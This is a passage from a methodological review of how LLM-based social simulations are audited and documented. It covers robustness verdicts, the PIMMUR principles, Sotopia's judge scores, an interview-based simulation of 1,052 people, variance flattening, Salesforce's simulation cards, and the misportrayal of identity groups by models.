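3. **Register the audit.** Before looking at results, they fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the criterion for success. They also list the dimensions they will leave untested.
4. **Report the sensitivity.** They give the size and uncertainty of each effect and state whether the claim met the criterion.
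5. **Scope the conclusion.** They choose one of four verdicts and limit it to the conditions they tested.

A change is context-relevant if it has a meaningful counterpart in human life or social theory. Ye and colleagues count the description of the game as relevant. If cooperation depends on that description, the claim should specify which description was used. Persona format is context-irrelevant, because formatting such as bullet points has no counterpart in real people. A conclusion that changes with the format depends on how the simulation was built.

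The audit depends mostly on this distinction, which can be abused. A researcher whose simulation fails the audit could reclassify the change that caused the failure as relevant, and then present the result as support for a slightly narrower claim. The best protection is to register in advance which changes count as relevant. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't preregister their own audits.

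### Turning a verdict into a caveat

Researchers can use a verdict from the Audit Card to write a precise caveat under the 2024 card's empty heading for caveats. In the table below, the first two caveats are invented and the last two use results from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example of a caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The claim met the criterion in every test, with adequate coverage and precision | Publishing sellers' floors lowered the average price by at least $2 with all 12 prompts and four models. We did not test markets with more than 50 people. |
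| Scope-limited | The claim holds under only some of the context-relevant conditions | Publishing floors lowered prices only when buyers read them before making an offer. |
| Implementation-sensitive | A context-irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion | GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with a prose persona and 23% with bullet points. These runs do not support a general claim that they cooperate. |
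| Inconclusive | Coverage or precision is too low to judge | Gemini's cooperation differed by up to 13.8 points between memory formats, but 30 runs were too few to distinguish this from chance. |

Ye and colleagues give the claim of stable cooperation an "Implementation-sensitive" verdict. They leave open whether the 6.2-point effect of memory format matters, because that depends on the tolerance. The claim would pass this test with a tolerance of ten points but fail with a tolerance of five. The tolerance therefore has to be entered on the card before the results are.

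Even a "Robust" verdict applies only to the simulation. Some researchers would restrict these simulations to generating hypotheses, because agreement between prompts doesn't make the agents human. Ye and colleagues reply that others already use such simulations to test policies, and that claims that pass an audit deserve more weight than those that don't, though less than evidence from people.

The first part of this reply shows that the field needs a standard, but it doesn't justify the policy uses. The second part is reasonable as long as the extra weight is small. If all the models learned the same wrong idea of how people bargain from similar training data, the error would remain through every change of prompt and model. Ye and colleagues require separate evidence that simulations match human behaviour before anyone generalises to people. Anthis and colleagues recommend restricting simulations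 to pilot and exploratory work, which seems right for most of these simulations for now.

Exploratory work can be valuable. Zhao and colleagues describe a year-long project in which a university's emergency planners helped to design simulations. The planners distrusted the predictions, but noticing what a simulation got wrong helped them to list real concerns, such as wheelchair ramps in an evacuation. But modellers can also use the label "exploratory" as an excuse. Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who found that modellers of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tended to call their models merely heuristic once critics had challenged them, without specifying the limits of the exploration. Modellers should therefore record the claim level on the card from the start.

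### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

An audit can show that a result is stable, but a stable result may still have the wrong explanation. Zhao and colleagues address this with their Mechanism Plausibility Scale, which grades a simulation as an explanation of something in the world. Each level adds one component to the one before:

- **Level 0:** a working simulation with no defined target. Agents trade furniture and the researchers watch.
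- **Level 1:** a measurable target. The researchers define a fall in average prices, and the simulation produces one.
- **Level 2:** a hypothesis about the cause, and a mapping between the simulation and the world. Prices fall because buyers see earlier deals, and the simulated notice board stands for a real site's list of sold items.
- **Level 3:** evidence that could count against the hypothesis. The researchers take buyers' budgets from a survey, remove the notice board and check whether prices still fall.

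The highest level, Level Ω, is a complete and certain account of the mechanism, which Zhao and colleagues consider unreachable. A lower level doesn't mean a worse simulation. Level 1 is enough to show that something can happen, but not to predict what a new rule would do, because the researchers haven't identified which part of the simulation produces the result.

Many studies try to make that jump. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2026) report that studies often rely on the output looking right, or on measures only loosely tied to the mechanism. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier review by the same two researchers found that 22 of 35 papers used believability as their main test. A believable Ana shows that the agent works, but the market around her could still behave nothing like a real one. Li and Tao make a similar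 point about policy comparisons, where an agent can produce a convincing transcript through the wrong decision process.

The scale and the Audit Card detect different problems. As a model of human cooperation, the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment would be at Level 1, since it has a measurable target but no stated mapping to real people. It would stay there even if every persona format had given the same result. Conversely, the results of a Level 3 simulation with excellent survey data could fail to hold when somebody rewrites the personas as bullet points.

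The scale is weakest at Level 3, which any relevant evidence is enough to reach. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria could distinguish better between strong and weak evidence. Readers can't see this difference on a card that gives only the level, so researchers should also describe the evidence.

### Five published studies under the PIMMUR principles

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, take a stricter approach and set conditions for any claim that a simulated society behaves like a human one. The team includes the first author of the 2024 card. Their six principles are:

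- **Profile:** agents differ in background, personality or values, and not just in name.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to what other agents do, and not to statistics supplied by the researcher.
- **Memory:** agents keep and update a lasting internal state.
- **Minimal control:** the instructions do not push agents toward the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** agents cannot work out what the experiment is testing.
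- **Realism:** researchers compare the outcome with data about real people, and not only with a theoretical model.

The team audited 42 studies published between 2023 and 2025 and could evaluate 34 of them. By their count, 90.7% broke at least one principle, and only three studies met all six. Given the studies' instructions, five language models identified the experiment in 47.6% of cases and flagged 65.3% of the prompts as steering the outcome. The second figure is less certain, because the models often flagged ordinary personality traits that human experts accepted.

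The team also reran five published experiments with changes to meet the principles.

| Subject | Change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Social balance | Agents infer who is friends with whom from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | No instruction to repeat the message "as accurately as possible" | The message drifted from the original faster |
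| Herd effect | A discussion replaces a count of other agents' answers | Agents followed the majority less, and in some set-ups not at all |
| Network growth | Agents talk to each other and cannot see who has the most friends | The pattern of a few very popular agents persisted and fitted the expected curve better |

The fake-news result is the easiest to interpret because the main change was a single instruction. Any new prompt can change a result by accident, so the researchers also reworded each version by about five words, and the gap remained. The original instruction is a premise, much like a rule in an older simulation, if the claim is that fake news spreads in a certain way among people with confirmation bias. It is a mistake if the claim is that the bias emerges by itself, because the instruction already supplies the bias. Zhao and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether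 such a prompt forces the result or deliberately represents a real mechanism.

The social-balance result is harder to judge. A group of three is balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. If one coin toss decided whether each pair were friends or enemies, five of the eight possible groups would be balanced, or 62.5%, and the original 60.7% would be unremarkable. If each agent instead tossed a coin for each of the other two, and both members of every pair had to agree, only five of the 64 possible outcomes would be balanced, or about 8%. A card for this experiment should include the chance rate.

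The same experiment is good evidence for the unawareness principle. Letting agents talk made almost no difference by itself, while hiding the experiment's purpose reduced the share of balanced groups by 26%. When the purpose was obvious, agents often cited balance theory in their reasoning. In the naming game, by contrast, critics could show only that models recognised the game when asked about it.

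Zhou, Huang and colleagues don't expect every simulation to follow all six principles. They accept that simple models are useful for isolating a cause, and ask researchers who break the principles to describe their findings as behaviour specific to the model. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment breaks at least two, since the usual prompt names the game and both agents have the same persona. These breaches hardly matter in a study of how language models react to formatting, but anyone who completes a card for the experiment should add that the results describe four models in one game and are not evidence of how people cooperate.

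## Fidelity and goal metrics in Sotopia and a simulation of 1,052 people

The 2024 card has separate fields for fidelity metrics and goal metrics because a simulation can do well on one and badly on the other. If the agent playing Ben gets the chair for $80 or less in every run, while human buyers with the same limit succeed half the time, the agent has an excellent goal score but is a poor model of a human buyer.

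In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), simulated fact-checkers running on Llama 3.1 showed a 24% improvement in accuracy over a human crowd on a six-level scale of truthfulness. That accuracy helps someone who needs statements checked, but the agents make too few of the crowd's mistakes to show which false statements ordinary people accept.

Software testers have the same problem with simulated customers. In the 2026 comparison described earlier, the software's success rate was a goal metric. The gap of up to 14.2 points between simulated and real customers measured the fidelity of the simulated customers, and the researchers could calculate it only because they had also recruited real people. A company that tested its software only with simulated customers would probably overestimate how well it would work with real ones.

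### Sotopia's seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scoring system used for the goal scores in the SCRIPT and AGENTS experiment. After each conversation, a judge scores each character on seven dimensions. The last two columns below give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average scores from human raters. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

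| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers | Correlation when models play | Correlation when people play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Immediate gains and long-term prospects | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship or the character's reputation got better or worse | 0.56 | 0.49 |
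| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour seems natural and fits the character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0.33 | 0.19 (n.s.) |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secrets | 0.22 | not given |

Goal completion and material benefits are goal metrics. Social rules and secrets belong in the card's field for social norms, and their best possible score is zero because Sotopia treats good conduct as the baseline. The judge scores believability without comparing the behaviour to anything people did, so it only resembles a fidelity metric.

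A small study with human players shows why this matters. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues took the 20 scenarios that were hardest for GPT-4 and collected 20 conversations between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. The players did not know whether their partner was human. GPT-4 scored 9.25 for believability, and people talking to other people scored 9.10. These scores did not reflect a difference that was clear from a simple word count, as GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8. GPT-4 also habitually rephrased its partner's last remark before answering. In one negotiation, it opened with its own target price of $454, while a human buyer opened at $400. Even this human baseline is limited, because the people were playing assigned characters in a chat window and not buying things for themselves.

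The human players also scored higher on reaching their goals, averaging 6.15 compared with GPT-4's 4.85. This difference almost disappears in Sotopia's overall score, the plain average of all seven dimensions, where people talking to people get 2.72 and GPT-4 gets 2.59.

The overall score can also be hard to compare between papers. Under the ranges in the table, it can run from −30/7 to 40/7, or about −4.3 to 5.7. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives a range of −25/7 to 45/7, which would be correct if one of the dimensions scored from −5 to 5 were scored from 0 to 10 instead. A card should therefore list each dimension separately, with its range.

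### Checking the model judge

To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 conversations. Several pre-qualified workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each character without knowing whether a model or a person had played it. GPT-4 received the same instructions and ran at temperature zero.

The judge did well on goal completion, but its scores for believability and secrets were much less reliable. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can replace human raters, with caution, on some dimensions when models play, but only on goal completion when people play. This is a problem for anyone comparing agents with people, because the same judge has to score both. The human raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.503, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so some of the judge's apparent errors may reflect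 the difficulty of the task.

Scores can correlate highly without being equal. A judge that added two points to every human score would have a correlation of exactly 1. When GPT-4's scores differed from people's, they were more often higher, and on social rules and secrets they were frequently higher than those of any human rater. A norms entry based on this judge alone would probably understate the number of violations. An average can also hide violations. GPT-4's average of −0.07 for social rules could mean that one character in a hundred scored −7 and the rest scored zero, so the entry should also count serious violations.

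Each new judge needs its own check. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can work out a society's unwritten rules, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score 70,000 statements of what agents believed the rule to be. The 1 to 7 scale has a written definition for every number, which other teams could easily reuse. Thirty people then assessed a sample of the scores, but they saw the judge's rating and reasons alongside each example, which may have drawn them towards agreeing. Sotopia's raters worked independently of GPT-4, so their agreement with it is better evidence.

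Human ratings matter even more if researchers also use the judge for training. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) uses GPT-4's scores as the training signal for social agents and collects human judgements as a check. Without that check, researchers could not tell whether the agents had become more capable or had only learned behaviour that GPT-4 scores highly.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

Sotopia's characters are fictional, so there is no real person whose behaviour they should match. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built each simulated person from one real person and compared the two. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The team has since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. The results below come from the revised version unless they mention GPT-4o, the original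 model.

A survey firm recruited US adults to fit quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In the summer of 2024, each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. It asked 99 scripted questions, adapted from an interview study called the American Voices Project, and about 82 follow-up questions of its own. The topics included childhood, health, debts, politics and experiences with the police. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words.

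They then completed four sets of tests:

- the core questions of the General Social Survey
- a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion
- five economic games with real money at stake, including the Prisoner's Dilemma
- five published experiments, with random assignment to a condition in each

Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview. The 1,052 people in the analysis are those who completed both rounds.

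To simulate a participant, the program gives the model the full interview transcript and up to four questions, with an instruction to answer exactly as that person would. Other conditions replace the transcript with a few demographic facts, a short self-description, or the person's answers to other survey questions, or combine it with those answers. Each simulated person answers alone, so the study tests the individuals a social simulation could use, but not how they interact.

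The interview and the survey asked some of the same things, such as where participants were born, so a model could have copied those answers from the transcript. Park and colleagues therefore removed 27 survey questions and scored the other 150. With all 177, the accuracy of the interview simulations would have been 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

### Consent and access

A two-hour life story is hard to anonymize, even with the name removed. Park and colleagues worked with their university's ethics board for more than six months on the consent procedure. They told participants that the data would be used to build models of how they might behave, and that other academics might get access to both the data and the models. The researchers replace names with pseudonyms, but warned participants that personal details could still get out and that future models might infer more from the same interview.

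Participants can withdraw at any time, and the team has promised to honour deletion requests as far as it can for 25 years after the study. Participants were paid $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus a bonus of up to $10 in each round that depended on the outcome of the games.

The code and aggregate results are public. Academic researchers can apply for the de-identified answers to the surveys, games and experiments, along with the simulations' answers. The team has not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and it rules out commercial use. An outside team can recalculate the scores but cannot rerun the interview simulations from public materials. The trade-off is sensible given what the transcripts contain, but a card should state which parts of the work others can check.

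It should also give the date of the dataset, since withdrawals would change the sample, and any competing interests. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. The team says it collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterwards. Stanford holds the data.

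### Normalised accuracy

People do not always give the same answer twice. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, so it would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to match every answer. The team therefore calculated a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions. Ana repeats 90 of her answers two weeks later, and her simulation matches 72 of her original answers, so its normalised accuracy is 72/90 = 0.80. Ben repeats 60, and his simulation also matches 60 of his original answers, so its normalised accuracy is 1.00. The average of the two is 0.90. Dividing the average accuracy by the average consistency instead gives 66/75 = 0.88.

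For the interview simulations, 69.44% divided by 79.53% is 0.87, but the published figure is 0.88, probably because the researchers calculated a ratio for each person before averaging.

| Information about the person | Accuracy on the survey | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.88 |
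| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

A score of 0.88 is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has a high baseline. Guessing the sample's most common answer to every question, without knowing anything about the individual, would be right 59.3% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. The demographic simulations hardly improve on this. The interview simulations cover half the distance between this baseline and people's own consistency, since (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50. This is a real improvement, and the fraction describes it much more clearly than 0.88 does.

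Normalising can also make a simulation seem to reproduce a person's answers as well as the person does when it doesn't. Simulations given both interview and survey answers produced personality profiles with an average correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, compared with 0.95 for participants' own retest, but the normalised figure was 1.00. Dividing person by person gives a lot of weight to anyone whose own answers were very inconsistent, because a small denominator produces a large ratio.

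The original version of the study became known for a normalised accuracy figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites it as about 85% with interviews and about 70% with demographic facts, and has to explain that this is not the share of answers the simulations got right. In the revised paper, GPT-4o's raw accuracy with interviews is 65.6%. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy and human consistency side by side in the main text, and a card should do the same.

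### The right average with too little variation

Five real buyers might offer $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100 for a chair, while five simulated buyers offer $78, $79, $80, $81 and $82. Both groups offer $80 on average, so comparing only the means would show a perfect match. But the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean, is $14.14 for the real buyers and $1.41 for the simulated ones. A seller who won't take less than $85 has two possible buyers in the real group and none in the simulated group.

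Park and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. When the simulations had only demographic facts, the standard deviation of their survey answers was 0.70 times that of the participants' answers. Adding interviews and survey answers raised the ratio to 0.87. Individual simulations also varied too little over time. The interview simulations of 200 people gave the same survey answer 96% of the time when run twice, while the people themselves repeated 80% of their answers.

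Too little variation within groups can make an experiment's effect look very large. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A $5 difference in offers gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is $10, and 5 if it is $1. In one of the five experiments, participants imagined being typists with either a strong or a weak bargaining position and decided whether to offer a client a free sample. Among the demographic simulations, all 513 in one condition made the same choice, compared with only 1 of 539 in the other. The resulting d was 32.4, while the real participants' was 0.33.

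The interview simulations were less extreme, but they still overstated effects by a median factor of 5.2. About a third of this overstatement came from reduced variation, and the rest came from larger differences between the groups. A researcher who used the simulated effects to plan these experiments would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition, but would need 21 to 145 based on the effects in real people, excluding one experiment where the human effect was close to zero.

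### How often researchers check

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies to see how often researchers test for this. Fourteen compared their results with some kind of human data. All 14 checked the mean, which matched in seven, partly matched in five and differed in two. Only nine checked the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and seven of those found less variation than among people. One of the other two used its measure of variance to test how stable the simulation was and did not compare it directly with real data.

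Wu and colleagues also judged how much each research question depended on differences between people. A study of whether a market reaches equilibrium may not need much variety, but a study of how opinions tip from one side to the other probably does. Nine studies had questions that depended heavily on these differences, and only four of the nine checked both mean and variance. Some made no comparison with people.

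One example in the review is a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the common human guesses of 33, 50 and 66 but chose the numbers in between far less often than people did. These results could be good enough to show that some players reason further ahead than others, but they would be a poor basis for estimating what share of people choose each number.

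The 21 studies came from leading conferences or had many citations, so the typical study may well do worse. Larooij and Törnberg's earlier finding that most papers relied mainly on believability also suggests this. Sotopia's results make that finding more worrying, because GPT-4 scored as high as people for believability while talking nearly three times as much.

Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report variance alongside the mean, and limit their claims to broad patterns in group behaviour when the variance is too low. This is good advice where human data exist. For many social networks and cultural questions there are no such data, and the card should say that nobody knows how realistic the variation is.

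### Individuals, groups and interactions

Fidelity also depends on what researchers compare. Park and colleagues calculated two kinds of correlation for the economic games. The first measures, for each person, whether the simulation gave more in the games where that person gave more. The interview simulations averaged 0.48 on this measure, largely because nearly everyone gives more in certain games. The second measures, for each game, whether the simulations of more generous people also gave more. Its average was 0.11, compared with 0.44 when the same people played again. An entry that reported only "correlation with human choices: 0.48" would give readers the false impression that the simulations could identify generous people.

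Even perfect predictions of individual choices would not guarantee a realistic group. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, prove this with a simple game in which two players try to make the same choice, 0 or 1. In the first round, both choose at random. In the second, the first player repeats that choice, which the second player has seen. Human second players copy it, so the pair always succeeds, while simulated ones do the opposite, so the pair always fails. Each player still chooses 1 half the time in every round, so the simulation matches people perfectly when researchers count one player at a time.

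The same team tested how much this matters with 30 tasks based on classic social experiments. They first asked models to predict the direction of an effect, such as whether a change would make people cooperate more or less. They then had agents act out both conditions and compared the outcomes. The best model scored 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation, and simulations tended to do worse when the effect depended on a longer chain of causes. A model can therefore predict an effect correctly and still fail to reproduce it when its agents interact.

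### The right behaviour for the wrong reasons

A simulation may get both the individual choices and the group outcome right and still be wrong about why people acted as they did. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) gives the example of two teenagers who post nothing on social media. One writes a post and deletes it for fear that friends will pass it on, while the other never thinks of posting. Their recorded behaviour is identical, but better privacy settings might help only the first. Similarly, a pregnant woman may miss an automated health call because she shares a phone, or ignore it because she distrusts the caller.

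Kim and Boggust call the missing quality representational adequacy. A simulation has it for a particular claim if the agents' reasons preserve the distinctions the claim depends on. They recommend recording the situation, reasoning and action for each decision, so that people from the population concerned can check whether the reasoning is familiar to them.

The argument is convincing for any study that explains behaviour or recommends a remedy, but it matters much less for a forecast of how many teenagers will post. Measuring reasons is difficult, and Kim and Boggust leave it as an open problem. A model's written reasoning may be made up afterwards and have had no effect on its choice. People also have limited insight into their own motives and may give the answer that sounds best. Until researchers have a reliable test, they can at least state on the card that the behaviour matched and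 that nobody compared the reasons.

### What to put in the metrics entry

Readers could interpret most scores if they knew the target population, the human baseline, the level of comparison, the judge and the uncertainty. The table gives one example for fidelity and one for goals.

| Detail | Fidelity of the interview simulations | GPT-4's goal score in Sotopia |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | US adults, from a quota sample of 1,052 interviewed in English; 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6% | None; the score describes GPT-4 in the 20 scenarios it found hardest |
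| Human baseline | 79.5% for the same people two weeks later; 59.3% for the most common answer | 6.15 out of 10 for people talking to people |
| Level of comparison | Individual answers to 150 survey questions, with no interaction | One character's result in a two-person conversation |
| Judge | None; an answer had to match exactly | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) at temperature 0; correlation with human raters of 0.71 for models and 0.78 for people |
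| Result and uncertainty | 69.4%; two runs gave the same answer 96% of the time for 200 people | 4.85 out of 10, from 40 conversations; significantly below the human score |

The human baseline needs a description of the people as well as a number. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether simulated people give consistent answers in interviews, compares them with 63 human participants. The researchers recruited in five waves and stopped when the average scores stabilized, which is a good reason for settling on 63. But they used snowball sampling, where participants recruit people they know, so a stable average might still not represent the wider population.

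Uncertainty should be reported for the specific claim being made, because even in a large study a claim can rest on only a few data points. Across the five experiments, effect sizes in the interview simulations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of real participants. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.99, because the correlation is based on only five experiments, even though the study has 1,052 people.

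## Ethical considerations in Salesforce's simulation cards and in simulated populations

The 2024 card has nothing under its "Ethical Considerations" heading. An older template has more on the subject. In 2020 Salesforce, a business software company, published what it called the first Simulation Card, for Foundation, an open-source program that simulates economies.

Foundation's agents used reinforcement learning, not language models. They tried actions, received a numerical reward for each result and gradually chose the actions that earned higher rewards more often. Simulated workers learned to earn money while a simulated government learned to tax them. Salesforce was looking for tax policies that would improve both equality and productivity.

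Salesforce's simulation card has eight sections, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Simulation Details gives the date, publisher, licence, contact and version numbers. Basic Information and Intended Use describe the program and the applications its developers had in mind. Factors lists the modelling assumptions, and Metrics and Quantitative Analyses cover how the developers measured the results. Ethical Considerations and Caveats and Recommendations contain guidance and warnings about applying the output to the real world.

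All five headings of the 2024 card are on this list, although its Simulation Details section covers the design of the agents rather than dates and versions. The card has no equivalent of Factors, which weakens the ethics entry because much of a simulation's bias comes from its assumptions.

### How one assumption becomes many datasets

In *The First Simulation Card for Ethical AI Simulations*, Salesforce argues that simulators need documentation like this card even more than datasets do. Designers create scenarios that interest them, and can build bias into them deliberately or unintentionally. A simulator also leaves more room for misuse than a fixed dataset because it can generate many datasets of different shapes and sizes. Salesforce says the ethical risk of a simulation is an order of magnitude higher than that of a dataset, but gives no measurement to support this.

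A simulated marketplace might give sellers from one neighbourhood chairs in worse condition. If the researchers release a dataset of 500 sales, an auditor can compare the neighbourhoods and attach a warning. Releasing the simulator gives everyone who runs it new sales with the same disadvantage, and a user who exports only the prices may never find out why some sellers earn less. But a simulator is easier to correct than a finished dataset, because someone who knows about the assumption can change it and run the program again. Salesforce's argument is therefore strongest for simulators whose assumptions nobody has listed.

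Salesforce designed Foundation so that anyone could modify it, but the card documents only the published version. A modified copy needs its own card, or at least a list of changes.

### The COVID-19 simulation

Salesforce then applied the same approach to the pandemic. The new program simulated COVID-19, vaccinations and unemployment in the United States, with federal subsidies and a separate policy for each state and Washington, D.C. *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* (2021) describes the work as a proof of concept that is not designed to inform, evaluate or develop real policy. A second simulation card covers the data sources, assumptions, variables, limitations, intended uses and basic performance.

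Before the release, the company commissioned an assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an outside organisation. BSR identified five risks:

- Policymakers might use the simulation, or press reports about it, to make decisions.
- Other people might use it for purposes its developers never intended.
- Users might rely on it too much, because a simulation has "a veneer of precision and objectivity".
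- Officials might adjust the settings until the program recommended the policy they already wanted.
- Someone might adapt the code to another country or a later pandemic without suitable data.

The warning about precision applies to nearly any simulation. If Ana and Ben's marketplace produces an average price of $79.37, the cents make the price look measured, even though it is an average of invented sales. Researchers can reduce the problem by rounding and reporting the range across runs.

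BSR also linked the risks to specific human rights. For example, the data were not broken down by race, gender or age, so a policy could look good on average and still harm a group that the simulation did not represent separately. Loosening health measures could lead to more deaths, and tightening them could reduce employment, schooling and freedom of movement. This is much more useful than a general warning that the simulation "may contain bias", because readers can see who could be harmed and how.

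Salesforce kept tools for optimising policy off the public website. People who wanted the code had to give their name, email address, affiliation and intended use, and agree to a code of conduct. These steps are more likely to prevent misuse than a disclaimer alone. The company advises against using the results for policy, but the post's title includes the phrase "Robust Policy Design", and a reader who remembers the title may well forget that advice.

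The cards also cannot be updated with risks or uses discovered since November 2023, when Salesforce archived the *Foundation + AI Economist* repository and made it read-only. The *ai economist* page on PyPI, a public catalogue of software, still directs users to the cards for the ethics review.

### When agents speak for a group

The COVID-19 simulation left groups out, whereas the agents in a simulation built on language models can speak for groups whose members may not recognise themselves in the portrayal.

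Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this with 3,200 participants in the United States in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. The study covers 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender. The researchers told four models to "speak from the perspective of" a person with each identity and collected 100 free-text answers per group from each model. They also collected answers from people with the identity (in-group) and from other people imitating them (out-group), such as a White participant answering as a Black person.

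The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were more similar to the in-group's answers or the out-group's. One method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the in-group and out-group answers closest to the model's. Using six such measures and four models gave each identity 24 comparisons on what it is like to be that person in American society, and 48 on two political questions. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the out-group imitations.

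| Persona | Life in American society (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | not given | 27 |
| Woman | not given | 26 |

The six measures analyse the same answers, so the comparisons are not independent. The counts show how far the measures agree, and shouldn't be read as 24 or 48 separate experiments. Demographic personas made hardly any difference in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, and the researchers found no misportrayal in those tasks.

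Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how models learn. Online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability, and when a text does mention a blind person, someone else may well have written it. In one example, GPT-4 answers a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision by saying that it cannot fully see images of crowds at the border, which is a sighted person's idea of what a blind person would bring up.

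For Black men and women, prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of a label such as "Black man" often made the models' answers more like in-group answers, though not in every model. The benefit was smaller for White names. A card should therefore record both the identity and how the prompt conveyed it.

All four models also gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on a rating scale. The method may explain some of this difference in ratings, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', but the other measures don't depend on those ratings. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its wording as varied as people's, but only because the text had become incoherent.

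Researchers sometimes add identities to prompts to get a wider range of ideas, for example when they look for problems with a new app. Wang and colleagues found that none of the four models they tested needed sensitive attributes to reach its widest range. In three of them, random personas with details such as a pet or a favourite meal produced the widest range. The demographic prompts also added stereotypes, such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" in GPT-4's replies as a Black woman.

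The researchers accept that a simulated participant may be justified in a pilot study, or when the material would distress real people. They see the greatest harm in simulating answers to questions that people have the authority to answer because of personal experience, such as what it is like to be non-binary.

### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

The four models in that study date from 2023. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Claude and two Llama models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, against surveys from the United States and 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explained. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans and 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the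 models.

Chen and colleagues present this as the opposite of flattening, but flattening within groups can cause it. The share that a group explains is

share explained = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Suppose two equally large groups average 2.5 and 3.5 on a five-point scale. The variance between the groups is 0.25. If the variance within each group is 1, group membership explains 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20% of the total variance. If a model reproduces the averages but makes the members of each group much more alike, so that the variance within each group falls to 0.1, group membership explains 0.25 ÷ 0.35 = 71%.

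Some evidence conflicts with Chen and colleagues' result. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that simulated answers were often very similar for groups whose real answers were very different. Its tasks include rating the appeal of websites, where a model may have no strong stereotype to apply. Researchers therefore can't assume they know in which direction a simulation errs, so they need to check both the variety within groups and the gaps between them.

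Errors like these can lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues found that a team using the models to identify the group with the strongest opinion on a subject would have chosen the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. On the international survey, the models also showed a large division between groups where real people had almost none in up to 41% of cases. The models offered little benefit to offset this risk, since none predicted individual answers better than a simple table of the usual answer for each demographic group. These results apply to agents built from a few demographic facts, and richer personas might do better.

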